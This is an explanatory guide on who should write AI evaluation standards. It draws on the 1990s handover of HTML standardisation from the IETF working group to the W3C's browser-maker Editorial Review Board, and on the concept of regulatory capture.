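# Browser makers and the HTML standard: a guide to who should write AI evaluation standards

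## What are standards bodies, capture and evaluation standards?

A standards body is an organisation that publishes technical specifications for others to follow, either by agreement or because the law requires it. The firms whose products a specification covers usually know the subject best, but they also have the most to gain from its wording, so every standards body must decide how much of the writing to leave to them. In 1995 and 1996, for example, control of HTML, the language of web pages, passed from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which is largely funded by its member organisations. A small group of companies at the W3C, including browser makers, agreed on the next version. The companies that build advanced AI models now face a similar choice over the rules for testing those models.

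### HTML, tags and browsers

HTML stands for HyperText Markup Language. A web page is a text file in which the author puts tags, short codes in angle brackets, around pieces of the text. The tag `<b>` before a word marks the start of bold type, and other tags mark a heading, a link or a cell in a table. A browser reads the file and draws the page. The author can't control which browser the reader uses, so the page displays correctly only if that browser interprets each tag as the author intended. Under the HTML 2.0 specification, which W3C keeps online, a browser ignores any tag it doesn't recognize and continues processing the file. That rule let browser makers try out new tags without breaking older browsers outright, but pages that used those tags could still become hard to read. In a browser that doesn't support tables, for example, a price list loses its rows and columns and becomes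 a run of words and figures.

An extension is an HTML feature that a browser maker ships before any standard includes it. Images inside the page began this way. According to Hoffmann's *Standards*, a chapter of a history of the web, the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, learned of them when everyone else did, from a mailing-list post by Marc Andreessen of the Mosaic browser. By the later 1990s, differences between browsers had spread from tags to the small programs that run inside pages. MIT's *Lecture 23 Web Standards* reproduces code from the period that finds an item on a page in three ways, one for W3C's standard, one for Microsoft's Internet Explorer and one for Netscape.

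According to Jupiter Communications figures cited in *State Of The Web Report Decries Browser Incompatibilities* (Clark, 1999), almost two-thirds of the top 100 websites came in multiple versions, which added at least 25% to the cost of building them. *Fighting for Standards*, a campaign document from the Web Standards Project, applies the same 25% to all sites, which goes well beyond the figures Clark reports. Readers with the "wrong" browser could find a page unusable, and the campaigners said people with disabilities were among those hurt most often.

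### Two ways to run a standards body

The IETF had no members in the 1990s. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Huizer and Crocker, 1994) let anyone join a working group's mailing list or attend its meetings, and people took part as individual engineers, whoever employed them. Decisions made in a meeting became final only after the group confirmed them on the mailing list, where people who could not afford to travel could comment. The IETF still has no members, and it still expects participants to speak for themselves, even when their employers pay them to attend.

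IETF groups decide by rough consensus. A proposal passes without a formal vote when the group has considered the objections and broad agreement remains. There is some dispute about how much agreement is enough. Under Huizer and Crocker's rules, the "dominant view" prevailed, and a group could identify it by ballot or by humming. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) argues that counting heads can never establish consensus. In Resnick's account, the chair has to judge that the group truly weighed an objection, and someone has to give the objector a reasoned answer. He also ruled out horse-trading, where two engineers each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal and both flaws go through. Resnick wrote partly to complain that IETF practice had drifted towards majority voting, so his account is better evidence of the ideal than of what any particular group did in 1995.

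The IETF also preferred to standardise what people had already built and tried. The HTML group's charter, IETF's *HyperText Markup Language (html)*, required the group to describe existing features before developing new ones, and barred discussion of new features from its mailing list until the description was finished. A descriptive standard is one that records what products already do instead of setting a new requirement.

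W3C, by contrast, began work in October 1994 with membership open only to organisations. W3C's *Description of the MIT W3 Consortium* put the price of full membership at $150,000 over three years and of affiliate membership at $15,000. Companies with gross sales above $50 million a year had to join as full members. Each member got one seat on an Advisory Committee. A users' association could join, but the rights went to its paid employees, not to the users who belonged to it. Berners-Lee's 1995 slide *W3C Membership* listed as benefits a voice in setting priorities and access to specifications and code before their public release. By March 1996 more than 120 organisations had joined, according to W3C's *The W3 Consortium Takes Leadership Role in the Development of HTML* (1996).

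W3C's Director, Berners-Lee, had final authority over every decision, and members' votes on proposals were only advisory. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) employed him and planned for a staff of about seven engineers under him. Hoffmann writes that Berners-Lee limited the proceedings to paying members so that discussion would stay close to things people were going to build.

Participants also had a different relationship with their employers. W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Process Document* (1999), a later and fuller set of rules, acknowledged that people in its groups represented their companies' interests as well as their own ideas. It defined consensus as substantial agreement, more than a simple majority. Unusually, a decision that split the market did not count as consensus, even if everyone in the room agreed to it. This condition protects users from rival versions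 of the web, but it also gives extra weight to any firm large enough to cause a split.

### Capture, influence and expertise

Capture is the common name for the fear that a rule-maker ends up working for the firms it makes rules for. People use the word loosely, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to tighten it. In their definition an industry captures regulation when, by its own "intent and action", it repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has three things to establish:

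- an account of the public interest, specific enough that a critic could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations fail on the last of these. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because a rule, even a good one, can benefit an industry by accident. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would in time come round to "the business and railroad view of things".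 Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this strictness will leave some real capture undiagnosed, because firms seldom write their intentions down. They think the opposite error, diagnosing capture where there is none, is far more common now.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry pressure has made the rules worse but the public is still better off than with no rules, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rules or starting again. Capture sometimes adds rules, but in what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get existing rules loosened or left unenforced. In cultural capture, a term they take from James Kwak, officials who deal with an industry every day come to see its problems the way people in the industry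 do.

All of this concerns government regulators, not voluntary standards bodies. The public interest is the part of the definition that is hard to apply to a standards body. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that a legislature has passed. A body with no legal mandate has no statute, so it has to be judged by its stated purpose and the people it claims to serve. For web standards, one possible measure is a ranking cited in the MIT lecture, which puts users' needs first, followed by those of page authors, browser makers and specification writers, with theoretical purity last. The lecturer calls this ranking "more aspirational in practice". Given a measure of this kind, the definition of capture can also apply to standards bodies. Firms have captured one when they have deliberately and repeatedly made its rules serve them at the expense of the people the rules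 are meant for.

Influence falls short of capture. Carpenter offered his definition to a panel that was trying to separate the two, according to The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). A browser maker that argues for a change and gets it has had influence, and nobody objects if the change also helps readers. A browser engineer who warns that a proposed feature would make every page slow to load is contributing expertise. The group needs that information, and a body that excluded such people would publish specifications nobody could build. But the people with this expertise also have an interest in the outcome. When they say a feature is too hard to build, outsiders often cannot tell whether that is true or whether they are objecting because a rival has already built it.

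### Four questions to ask of a standards body

Since intent is so hard to see directly, it helps to look at where a firm could exert it. Four questions do this for any standards body:

1. Who drafts the text?
2. Whose preferences prevail when interests conflict?
3. Can outsiders change the text?
4. Can a powerful firm ignore the body, or leave it?

Drafting matters because everyone else has to argue for any change to the draft. At the IETF, a self-selected "design team" could write most of a specification in private, but it had to present all its work to the full group. W3C's 1994 terms required a member organisation to sponsor each proposal. The sponsor supplied a complete draft and named an "Architect", who would rule on issues as they came up.

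The best evidence of whether browser makers or page authors control a standard is which side gave way when they wanted different things, and whether the same side gave way each time. Cases where they agreed don't show who is in charge. This evidence is hard to find in a rulebook, because the formal rules identify who announces a decision (a working group chair at the IETF, the Director at W3C), and the decision does not always follow that person's wishes.

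The IETF was much more open to outsiders than W3C. Anyone could object on an IETF mailing list and then appeal, first to the group's chair and then through three higher levels. Under W3C's standard procedure, members completed a one-month trial review and a three-month technical review before a three-month public review began. The Architect had to answer issues that the public raised, but members had already voted twice by then. The Director and the Advisory Committee could also approve a different procedure.

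The last question is whether a firm has power over a standard that the body's rules don't give it. Neither body could compel anyone to adopt a standard. Hoffmann quotes Sally Khudairi, W3C's former head of communications, as saying "we can't force members to implement things." A firm that can defeat a standard by declining to build it holds an implementation veto, which grows stronger as the firm gains users. Such a firm may never need to lobby, because the people drafting the text can guess what it will refuse. Even a body with admirable rules on drafting and access could still give in to it.

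### What an AI evaluation standard contains

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. An evaluation standard specifies how to run the test and what follows from the result. It has five parts, illustrated here with an invented standard for a model's ability to break into computer networks:

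- Test method, meaning the task and its scoring: the model must reach a marked file on a simulated company network within eight hours.
- Elicitation, the effort that the tester makes to bring out the model's full ability: the tester gives the model standard hacking tools and ten attempts at the task.
- Reporting: the developer publishes the result of every attempt, along with the exact version of the model.
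- Action threshold, the result that triggers a response: if the chance of at least one success in the permitted attempts exceeds 50%, the developer withholds the model until it has added safeguards.
- Qualification of testers: only a laboratory with no financial stake in the developer may run the test.

These parts interact, and a change to one can undo the effect of another. Suppose the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. With one attempt allowed, its chance of success is 10%, far below the threshold. With ten, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the developer has to hold the model back. A developer that wanted a lenient standard could leave the threshold alone and argue for fewer attempts, which looks like a technical detail. So we need to ask the four questions of each part separately.

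OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who said the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That schedule leaves little time to settle who will write the body's rules.

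## Why did the IETF close its HTML working group?

The IETF's HTML working group started in 1994 and closed on 12 September 1996, the date of a notice from its chair, Eric Sink, on W3C's *IETF HTML WG*. It had published one version of HTML and failed to agree on the next. Meanwhile, the largest browser makers had begun to settle HTML among themselves at the W3C. They first met ten months before the IETF group closed, although one insider history puts the closure before the W3C set up its own board, which would suggest that the companies filled a gap.

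### HTML 2.0

The working group's first task under its IETF charter was to describe existing HTML, covering everything up to images and forms. By December 1994 this description seemed almost finished. According to *Minutes of the HyperText Markup Language Working Group (HTML)* (Magliery, 1995), Sink reported that the document was "basically done", and the strongest feeling in the group was "Finish it!" Members agreed to send it for approval unless someone raised a serious objection on the mailing list within two weeks. In *Trip Report*, Sink (1994) gave the same news to the IETF official who oversaw the group.

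The HTML 2.0 specification took almost another year. In April 1995 Dan Connolly, its main editor, asked the group to declare it complete, and one member, David Morris, dissented. Sink (1995) reported in *Minutes of the HyperText Markup Language Working Group (HTML)* that the text had changed so much in the days before the meeting that nobody had had time to review it properly. The group was also still arguing over how to leave room for alphabets beyond the Western European ones, which mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to publish in Russian or Japanese. It agreed that HTML 2.0 was not quite ready.

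The IETF published HTML 2.0 in November 1995 as RFC 1866, according to IETF's *Daniel W. Connolly*, a list of Connolly's documents. (RFC stands for Request for Comments, the series in which the IETF publishes its specifications.)

### The HTML 3.0 draft

Dave Raggett, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard who later worked at the W3C, edited the next version. His 150-page draft of March 1995 covered tables, footnotes, mathematics, style sheets (rules that set a page's appearance separately from its text) and a new image tag that he hoped would replace the one from Mosaic. *A history of HTML* (Addison Wesley Longman, 1998), a chapter of a book that Raggett co-wrote, describes seeking consensus on such a long document as "optimistic" when everyone wanted a say in it.

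Tables alone caused a serious dispute. Some members wanted HTML to match CALS, a table format that the US Navy and others used in complex technical documents. About 18 people met on the evening of 5 April 1995 and settled the main points. Raggett gave way on one new tag but kept most of his design.

At the same series of meetings, Connolly proposed splitting HTML 3.0 into small specifications so that tables could go ahead without waiting for mathematics. Most of those present liked the idea, although Raggett worried about the extra work for him. So within about a week of the draft's publication, the group had turned away from approving it as a whole. IETF drafts expire after six months unless their authors revise them, and HTML 3.0 expired without agreement. Meanwhile, browser makers each built the parts they liked and advertised support for HTML 3.0, even though it was not a standard.

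Netscape was also adding its own tags. At the December 1994 meeting, Berners-Lee went through Netscape's documentation and picked out the additions missing from Raggett's draft, such as tags for centring text and changing fonts. Nobody from Netscape was there, and the group had little time to discuss the additions. In September 1995 Netscape proposed frames, which divide a page into separately scrolling areas, but it built them into its browser before anyone else had much chance to comment. On a public mailing list the following January, Meyer (1996) blamed Netscape for replacing quiet experiments and standards with heavily publicised extensions, and said he thought Microsoft's new tags were the obvious result.

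### The meetings of March 1996

The group met on 4 and 7 March 1996 to decide its future. The minutes, IETF's *HTML Working Group Meeting* (1996), open with a warning that they are unedited, and most of the remarks are in a note-taker's shorthand.

John Klensin, the area director (the IETF official responsible for a set of working groups), began by asking what purpose the HTML group served. He said the IETF should lead if industry practice was broken and otherwise consolidate what industry was doing. One option he gave was for the IETF to drop HTML. He ended by saying that a group with no tie to the market had no role in the IETF.

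Sink said more bluntly, "This working group as it lives cannot go on." He thought the group's charter required it to lead the standard and that it had not done so. That was a little harsh, since the group had published its description of existing HTML four months earlier, though it had not since agreed on new features.

Much of the argument concerned the W3C. Raggett said that the W3C would lead HTML's development with the browser makers and could then hand documents to the IETF. Sink said the W3C planned to write specifications, not standards, and did not claim the breadth of review the IETF could offer. Ted Hardie, speaking as a content provider, objected that the W3C "keeps quacking and won't say duck", meaning that it did most of a standards body's work without having to clean up afterwards or ask anyone to comply. Klensin replied that the W3C had called itself a standards body many times,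 but never in front of the IETF.

Murray Altheim objected to the handover itself. He said the W3C, with the browser makers behind it, would "dump specs in our laps". He called it "delusional" to expect real public discussion after the browser makers had agreed, and he didn't want the group to become a rubber stamp. The W3C's plans gave him some grounds for worry. On the day of the first session, the W3C announced its Editorial Review Board, the small group of company representatives that was to define new versions of HTML. It promised public review of specifications once they were "in a suitably complete form".

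Larry Masinter of Xerox disputed the suggestion that browser makers weren't taking part. He said the group had made progress on particular features, such as support for more languages, and that its real difficulty was with numbered versions of the whole language. The history of HTML 3.0 supports him on the last point.

The group then sorted its unfinished work:

| Topic | Decision on 4 March |
|---|---|
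| Support for more languages | Finish |
| Tables | Finish |
| Uploading files through a form | Finish |
| Embedded objects, such as small programs | Wait for the W3C; adopt its specification if uncontroversial |
| Style sheets | No agreement; let the W3C coordinate the browser makers |
| Clickable areas within images | No agreement; resistance "more political than technological" |

At the second session, someone complained that the group could make no progress on embedded objects because the W3C controlled all changes to the draft. Members agreed to remove the draft from the IETF's archive until the W3C produced a new one.

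The group held no formal vote on closing, but several people favoured it. Masinter wanted to finish the work in progress and then close. Keith Moore would have allowed one more meeting. Paul Hoffman thought the IETF could return if the W3C "screws up". Pete Resnick, who later wrote the essay on humming, suggested a series of short-lived groups, each to review a particular W3C proposal. Josh Cohen asked how anyone would contain the split between browsers without a working group, and the minutes record no direct answer.

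### The order of events

The Addison Wesley Longman history says that the IETF dismantled the group in December 1995, because it was too slow to reach consensus. The March minutes and the closing notice both contradict this. For most of 1996 the IETF group and the companies' board existed side by side:

| Date | IETF working group | Companies at the W3C |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | Publishes HTML 2.0 | Browser makers meet near Chicago |
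| February 1996 | Still open | W3C forms the Editorial Review Board |
| March 1996 | Debates its future | W3C announces the board |
| May 1996 | Still open | W3C announces HTML 3.2 |
| September 1996 | Closes | |

The error may reflect the point at which Raggett and his colleagues gave up on HTML 3.0 at the IETF. It matters because it changes the W3C's role. By Raggett's dates, the W3C formed its board after the open process had ended, but the corrected dates show that the companies had agreed on the next version of HTML while the open group was still formally responsible for developing it.

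### Eric Sink's two roles

Sink, who chaired the IETF group, worked for the browser maker Spyglass and led the team that wrote its browser. Spyglass licensed its software to other firms, and its most important customer was Microsoft. Sink (2003) wrote in *Memoirs From the Browser Wars* that Internet Explorer 2.0 was "basically Spyglass Mosaic with not too many changes". In November 1995 he attended the browser makers' meeting near Chicago, and he sent the IETF group's closing notice from his Spyglass address.

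Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, also had a role in both organizations. An IETF listing from April 1995 names him as the working group's co-chair. Sink also recalled that Berners-Lee took him aside in May 1994, before the working group had its charter, to share his plans for the W3C.

In the March minutes, Sink introduces the Editorial Review Board and says he is now speaking "as ERB chair, not W3C chair". The minutes can't be right, because he never chaired the W3C. He probably didn't chair the board either. According to the Addison Wesley Longman history, which praises Connolly for making sure that everyone at the board's raucous meetings had a say, Connolly was its chair. The W3C's announcement that May, *The W3 Consortium Announces HTML 3.2* (1996), quoted Sink as chair of the IETF group and gave him no title on the board. In *Publications and Writings*, Connolly lists himself as chair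 of the W3C's HTML 4.0 working group, which was the board under a later name. Most likely, Sink said he was speaking for the board and not as chair of the IETF group, and the note-taker recorded it wrongly.

Even so, Sink had a clear conflict of interest, because he ran the debate on the group's future while also speaking for the body that was taking over its work. He disclosed the conflict, and the minutes contain little evidence that he forced the result. Klensin had already raised the idea of dropping HTML, other members proposed closing the group, and Sink missed the second session. His position may have mattered more in a less visible way, since the group's chair had little reason to compete with the companies' board. He later wrote that any group without Netscape and Microsoft was "doomed to irrelevance".

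### The size of the group

The Addison Wesley Longman history puts much of the blame on the working group's size. It compares the group to a hundred people trying to design a house, and quotes one enthusiast who came back from three days away to more than 2,000 messages. It says members spent so long on email that they had no time left for programming. This is an anecdote rather than a count of the list's traffic, but Moore made a similar complaint at the March meeting, where he said a group that size could not develop new standards.

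Large groups can divide their work, however. In December 1995, around 100 people attended a session of the IETF group for HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, according to draft IETF minutes. Masinter (1995) reported that the group would split the review of its next draft among separate sub-groups. The HTML group had done the same in April, when 18 people settled the tables dispute in an evening. Size helps explain why a 150-page draft failed, but it is a less convincing reason to close a group that had already agreed to work in smaller pieces.

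### Commercial conflict

Money may have been the problem. A company whose design becomes the standard doesn't have to pay to rebuild its product, but its rivals do. As the web became a business, people in the group had more reason to hold out for their own designs.

The best statistical evidence on this comes from Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a manuscript by an economist at Boston University. He starts with a model of a committee in which each member sponsors one proposal and the committee can adopt only one. The winner gains a private benefit, ω. It can offer the losers concessions, but a concession that costs the winner 1 is worth only γ to the loser, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Members compare the best offer on the table with what they might get by waiting. Some waiting is useful, because proposals improve. Simcoe proves that the committee waits too long only when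 two conditions hold together:

- ω > 0, so that members care whose proposal wins;
- γ < 1, so that the winner cannot fully buy off the losers.

To test this, he collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured how commercial each group was by the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems, so he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same group, but only standards carry the IETF's endorsement. Harder problems should therefore delay both kinds of document, while fights over the endorsement should delay standards more.

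Standards slowed more than other documents as commercial participation rose. In Simcoe's main estimate, based on 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or nearly eight months. His alternative methods gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point. Standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed by about five more months, perhaps because those authors had less to trade. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), the published version, reaches the same general conclusion.

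The effect was fairly strong in the IETF's Applications Area, which included HTML, at 7.5 to 9 days per point. But it was weak in the years of HTML 2.0 and 3.0. For drafts first submitted in 1993 and 1994, when work on HTML 2.0 began, Simcoe found essentially no effect. For 1995 and 1996, the years of HTML 3.0, he estimated about 5 days per point, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. His main estimate also excludes drafts that expired, as HTML 3.0 did, although the effect has the same direction in a separate model that includes them.

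HTML 2.0 wasn't slow by the IETF's standards. It was published about 16 months after Connolly and his colleagues circulated a draft in July 1994. In Simcoe's data, standards first submitted in 1994 took an average of 514 days, or about 17 months, from the first draft to the last revision. But Microsoft released the first version of Internet Explorer in August 1995 and the second that November. At the IETF's usual pace, even a working group free of commercial conflict would have fallen several browser releases behind.

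The disputes in the minutes don't look much like fights between browser makers either. The tables dispute was between Raggett and users of technical documentation, and HTML 2.0 stalled partly over alphabets. When another member proposed a font tag in December 1994, a "short religious war" followed over whether HTML should control a page's appearance at all. Image maps may be an exception, given the remark about politics. In Simcoe's model, rivals stay in the committee and fight because they want its endorsement. He didn't expect firms to avoid such fights by going elsewhere, since the IETF had few competitors in internet standards. But the IETF did have a competitor for HTML, which Netscape and Microsoft preferred.

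### The browser makers' absence

Masinter was right that browser makers attended. Lou Montulli of Netscape took part in the April 1995 meeting and promised that Netscape would add file uploads as soon as it could. But he also mentioned that Netscape's browser didn't ignore text in a page's header, so code was appearing at the top of some pages. Berners-Lee replied that, under HTML 2.0, browsers were clearly supposed to ignore it. The minutes record no promise to change the browser, and a company whose engineer took part in the meetings could still ship what it liked.

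In practice, Netscape could veto parts of HTML by not implementing them, because other companies had to follow its browser even when it departed from the standard. Sink recalled that if Spyglass's browser displayed a page differently from Netscape's, people considered it a bug. His team therefore copied Netscape's mistakes even where its own browser had already followed the specification.

By March 1996 the two largest browser makers preferred the W3C to the IETF. Near the end of the first session, Sink told the group that the companies everyone had avoided naming were Netscape and Microsoft, and that they most wanted to work with the W3C. He had an interest in saying so, but both companies were already on the W3C's Editorial Review Board, which supports his claim.

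The size and ambition of the HTML 3.0 draft explain its failure better than the browser makers' departure does, because the draft was in trouble before the companies first met. W3C's *Earlier work in IETF on HTML 2.0, tables, internationalization and file upload* (1999), an outline from a talk, lists the lack of progress first and the W3C's approach to browser makers second. The departure explains why the IETF didn't try again. The IETF could have broken the work into smaller pieces, as it had already planned to do, but the companies that would have to build those pieces were now agreeing on them elsewhere.

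As a result, ordinary users lost a way to take part, since individuals could not join the W3C. That June, in a message copied to the W3C's board, Salomon (1996) complained that the consortium's standards followed the needs of software companies and their large customers. In early September, another member of the public list asked where people should send their demands once the IETF was no longer involved. Altheim (1996), who by then worked for Spyglass too, answered that they could start a new IETF group if enough people wanted one. He had been drafting a modular version of HTML as a base for experiments, but had held it back because he lacked time and saw little point in submitting it to a group that was dissolving.

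## How did the browser makers' group at the W3C write HTML 3.2?

The W3C's Editorial Review Board wrote HTML 3.2 mostly by recording what the leading browsers already did. Company representatives agreed among themselves on which features to include, and the W3C announced the result before it had a public draft. HTML 3.2 gave web authors a common version to work from, but it left out most of what the HTML 3.0 draft had offered blind readers, who had to wait for HTML 4.0 at the end of 1997.

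### The meeting near Chicago

The W3C was looking for a faster way to write specifications before the companies met. In September 1995, Fielding (1995), who was drafting the HTTP specification while visiting the W3C, told the IETF's mailing lists that the consortium was "toying with the idea" of review panels. Each panel would use a closed mailing list and respond to design ideas immediately. Fielding kept his own HTTP drafts in the open IETF process and called the comparison between the two processes a "specification bake-off". He expected the IETF's leaders to shut down both the HTML and HTTP groups if the open process turned out slower.

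Two months later Raggett called the browser makers together. According to the Addison Wesley Longman history, the companies sent Lou Montulli of Netscape, Charlie Kindel of Microsoft, Eric Sink of Spyglass, Wayne Gramlich of Sun Microsystems and Jonathan Hirschman of Pathfinder, Time Warner's group of websites. Raggett, Berners-Lee and Connolly came from the W3C. Hirschman was the only one whose employer was mainly a publisher.

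The history credits the meeting with "quick and effective decisions" but gives few details, and Raggett, who co-wrote the history, was describing his own initiative. One result that is easier to trace is a W3C-listed draft that the same eight people put their names to in April 1996. The draft was for OBJECT, a single tag for placing video, programs and other media in a page. Browser makers had been using at least four different tags for this.

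### The Editorial Review Board

The W3C turned this informal group into the Editorial Review Board in February 1996. The Addison Wesley Longman history lists W3C staff and representatives from IBM, Microsoft, Netscape, Novell and SoftQuad, which sold a program for writing web pages. The W3C's announcements add Spyglass in March and Sun in May. Pathfinder endorsed HTML 3.2, but the W3C did not list it among the seven companies that developed the specification.

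The board worked by telephone and email and met about every three months. Anyone proposing a feature circulated a written specification before the meeting and explained the reasons for it there. Each representative then said whether to include the feature or "kick it out". The history describes persuasion and at least one bargain, in which Netscape and Microsoft each gave up a tag, but it doesn't mention votes.

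Raggett (1996) reported in *Meeting Notes 24-June-96* that the board had met in Toronto and put off deciding how a specification should advance once it had the board's consensus. A new W3C committee would work that out. The W3C had already announced HTML 3.2 six weeks earlier.

### From announcement to Recommendation

On 4 March 1996, as the IETF group met to debate its future, the W3C announced that it had agreed with "market leaders" to standardise multimedia objects, style sheets, forms, scripting, tables, high-quality printing and better access for people with impaired sight. On 7 May it announced HTML 3.2, which dealt properly with only the tables. Microsoft's John Ludwig said that Internet Explorer 2.0, released the previous November, already supported the new version.

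The text came later, with a W3C working draft out by 9 September 1996. In that draft, *HTML 3.2 Reference Specification*, Raggett (1996) warned readers to treat it only as work in progress. In November the W3C sent its members a near-final version and invited public comments until 15 December. Connolly told the public list on 11 November that staff would try to answer everyone, but only members of the W3C's Advisory Committee were guaranteed a response. The members voted in favour, and HTML 3.2 became a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard, on 14 January 1997.

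That was 14 months after the Chicago meeting. HTML 2.0, which also described existing practice, had taken the IETF about 16 months from its first circulated draft, so the closed process was only slightly faster at producing a finished standard. But the companies needed only six months to reach an agreement they could announce, and that may have mattered more. According to Index DOT Html, a reference site on the language, authors and browser makers adopted HTML 3.2 as the replacement for HTML 2.0 before the W3C approved it.

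### What the board put in

Raggett (1997), in *HTML 3.2 Reference Specification*, described the aim as capturing "recommended practice as of early '96". The main additions were features that browsers had already shipped:

| Feature | Use | Treatment in HTML 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Rows and columns, or page layout | A "widely deployed subset" of the IETF's table specification |
| APPLET | Small Java programs inside a page | Included; all Java-enabled browsers supported it |
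| Text flow around images | Magazine-style layout | Included, with a warning that browsers spaced it differently |
| FONT | Size and colour of text | Included, but Raggett wrote that later versions might phase it out |
| CENTER | Centred text | Kept "on account of its widespread deployment" |

Netscape had introduced CENTER before it supported DIV, a tag from Raggett's HTML 3.0 draft that could do the same job. HTML 3.2 includes both because so many pages used CENTER that removing it would have made the standard less useful. Raggett defined CENTER as shorthand for a centred DIV and recommended DIV as the more general solution.

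A descriptive standard of this kind is still useful. Before HTML 3.2, a small company that wanted its browser to handle FONT had to study how other browsers behaved. Raggett's text specified that sizes run from 1 to 7 and that `size="+1"` on a page with a base size of 3 means size 4. The specification also included a document type definition (DTD), a formal grammar that lists each tag, the settings it accepts and what it may contain. A program can use the DTD to check a page for errors without opening a browser.

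The board also had to choose among existing features. Raggett wrote that HTML 3.2 included widely used settings for a page's appearance if browsers had been shown to handle them compatibly. He left out the setting for choosing a typeface, which only some browsers supported. HTML 3.2 also omitted frames, although Netscape had shipped them. The standard was therefore closer to the set of features the main browsers shared than to everything they supported.

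Many page authors wanted that. Khare (1996), in *Article on HTML standards highlights 3.2*, reposted a PC Week report about Eric Monson, who ran a site for job seekers. Monson had used Netscape's tags for tables and font sizes, but they crashed some older browsers, and he received "virtual bags full of angry Email". In most cases, he had gone back to "the lowest common denominator of HTML". HTML 3.2 couldn't repair the old browsers, but it gave people like Monson an agreed list of what new ones should support.

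HTML 3.2 used some of the open group's work. Its table specification and its method for uploading files through a form both came from the IETF.

### What the board left out

In W3C's *Introducing HTML 3.2*, staff gave the size of HTML 3.0 as the reason for dropping it.

A comparison of W3C's *Introduction to HTML 3.0* with the final text of HTML 3.2 shows how much went:

| Feature in HTML 3.0 | Purpose | In HTML 3.2 |
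|---|---|---|
| MATH | Equations | Nothing |
| FIG | Images with full descriptions and links for readers who can't see them | The older image tag, with an optional short description |
| Short names for table rows and columns | Reading tables aloud or in braille | Nothing |
| NOTE | Warnings and footnotes | Nothing |
| BANNER | A fixed strip for logos and navigation | Nothing |
| Tabs | Horizontal positioning of text | Nothing |
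| CLASS | A label that lets a style sheet pick out an element | Nothing |
| New form fields | Sliders, drawing on images, audio, file upload | File upload only |
| Style sheets | Appearance kept separate from content | A placeholder tag whose contents browsers must hide |

Three of these losses affected people who used speech or braille. HTML 3.0 had richer descriptions for images, short table headings, and equations structured so that a speech program could pause in the right places. HTML 3.2 had none of these. Raggett called the short description of an image "vital" for speech-based browsers, and he warned that tables used for page layout typically caused trouble for them. But the DTD made the description optional, and the specification allowed tables for layout.

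The omission doesn't necessarily mean that anyone on the board opposed access for blind readers. The W3C had promised such access in March and said that work on it would continue. The features existed mainly in experimental browsers such as Arena and UdiWWW, so a standard limited to widespread practice was bound to omit them. But a feature meant for a minority of readers may never become widespread until a standard includes it.

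### The dispute on the public mailing list

Many people on the W3C's public list, www-html, learned about HTML 3.2 from the press. On 8 May Crocker (1996) complained that a CNET news item had given the new version the weight of a standard, although the list had not reviewed it. He expected people to start writing pages to it. He asked whether the W3C wanted to hear from those who couldn't afford "the 15,000" because they represented the non-commercial side of the internet. He wrote that the list might have suggested minor repairs, such as restoring CLASS, if it had seen the new version earlier.

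Others didn't know how to object. Macrides (1996) asked whether there was any process for reversing choices he considered ill-advised. Lunde (1996) blamed some of the confusion on the W3C, whose process for public comment hadn't been clear to everyone.

On 16 May 1996, a week after Crocker's message, Connolly told people who had written in to support the BANNER tag, "Please stop voting." HTML 3.2 was descriptive, so requests for new features were out of scope. He wanted test cases, changes to the DTD and suggested wording. He was willing to discuss how to describe FONT, CENTER and CLASS, but said the specification's editor wasn't reading the list yet. CLASS was not in the final version.

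Altheim objected the same day. He wrote that HTML 3.2 described only the products of W3C members, and that the real "current state of affairs" was much broader. Connolly answered that the draft represented the board's consensus and was now up for public review. In the same message he acknowledged that there was no working draft yet, only "some pre-release materials", and said that the board had finished most of its technical discussions.

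Altheim worked for Spyglass, one of the seven companies that had developed HTML 3.2, so his wasn't simply an outsider's complaint. He had also found the weakness in calling a standard descriptive, which is that somebody has to choose which products to describe. Arena and UdiWWW were also existing browsers, and they supported parts of HTML 3.0. By selecting what was widespread, the board gave most weight to decisions that Netscape and Microsoft had already made.

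Paul Prescod (1996) went further and said he could see no benefit in standardising something that about a hundred books already described, except to make the browsers behind it look legitimate. Connolly (1996) replied that the books didn't contain a DTD, which had value whether or not anyone ratified it. He conceded that the new version by itself "adds little value to the web", but said it gave the W3C the position of leadership it needed to get style sheets, OBJECT and better forms into use. Prescod answered that a standard made of Netscape's tags put Netscape in the lead.

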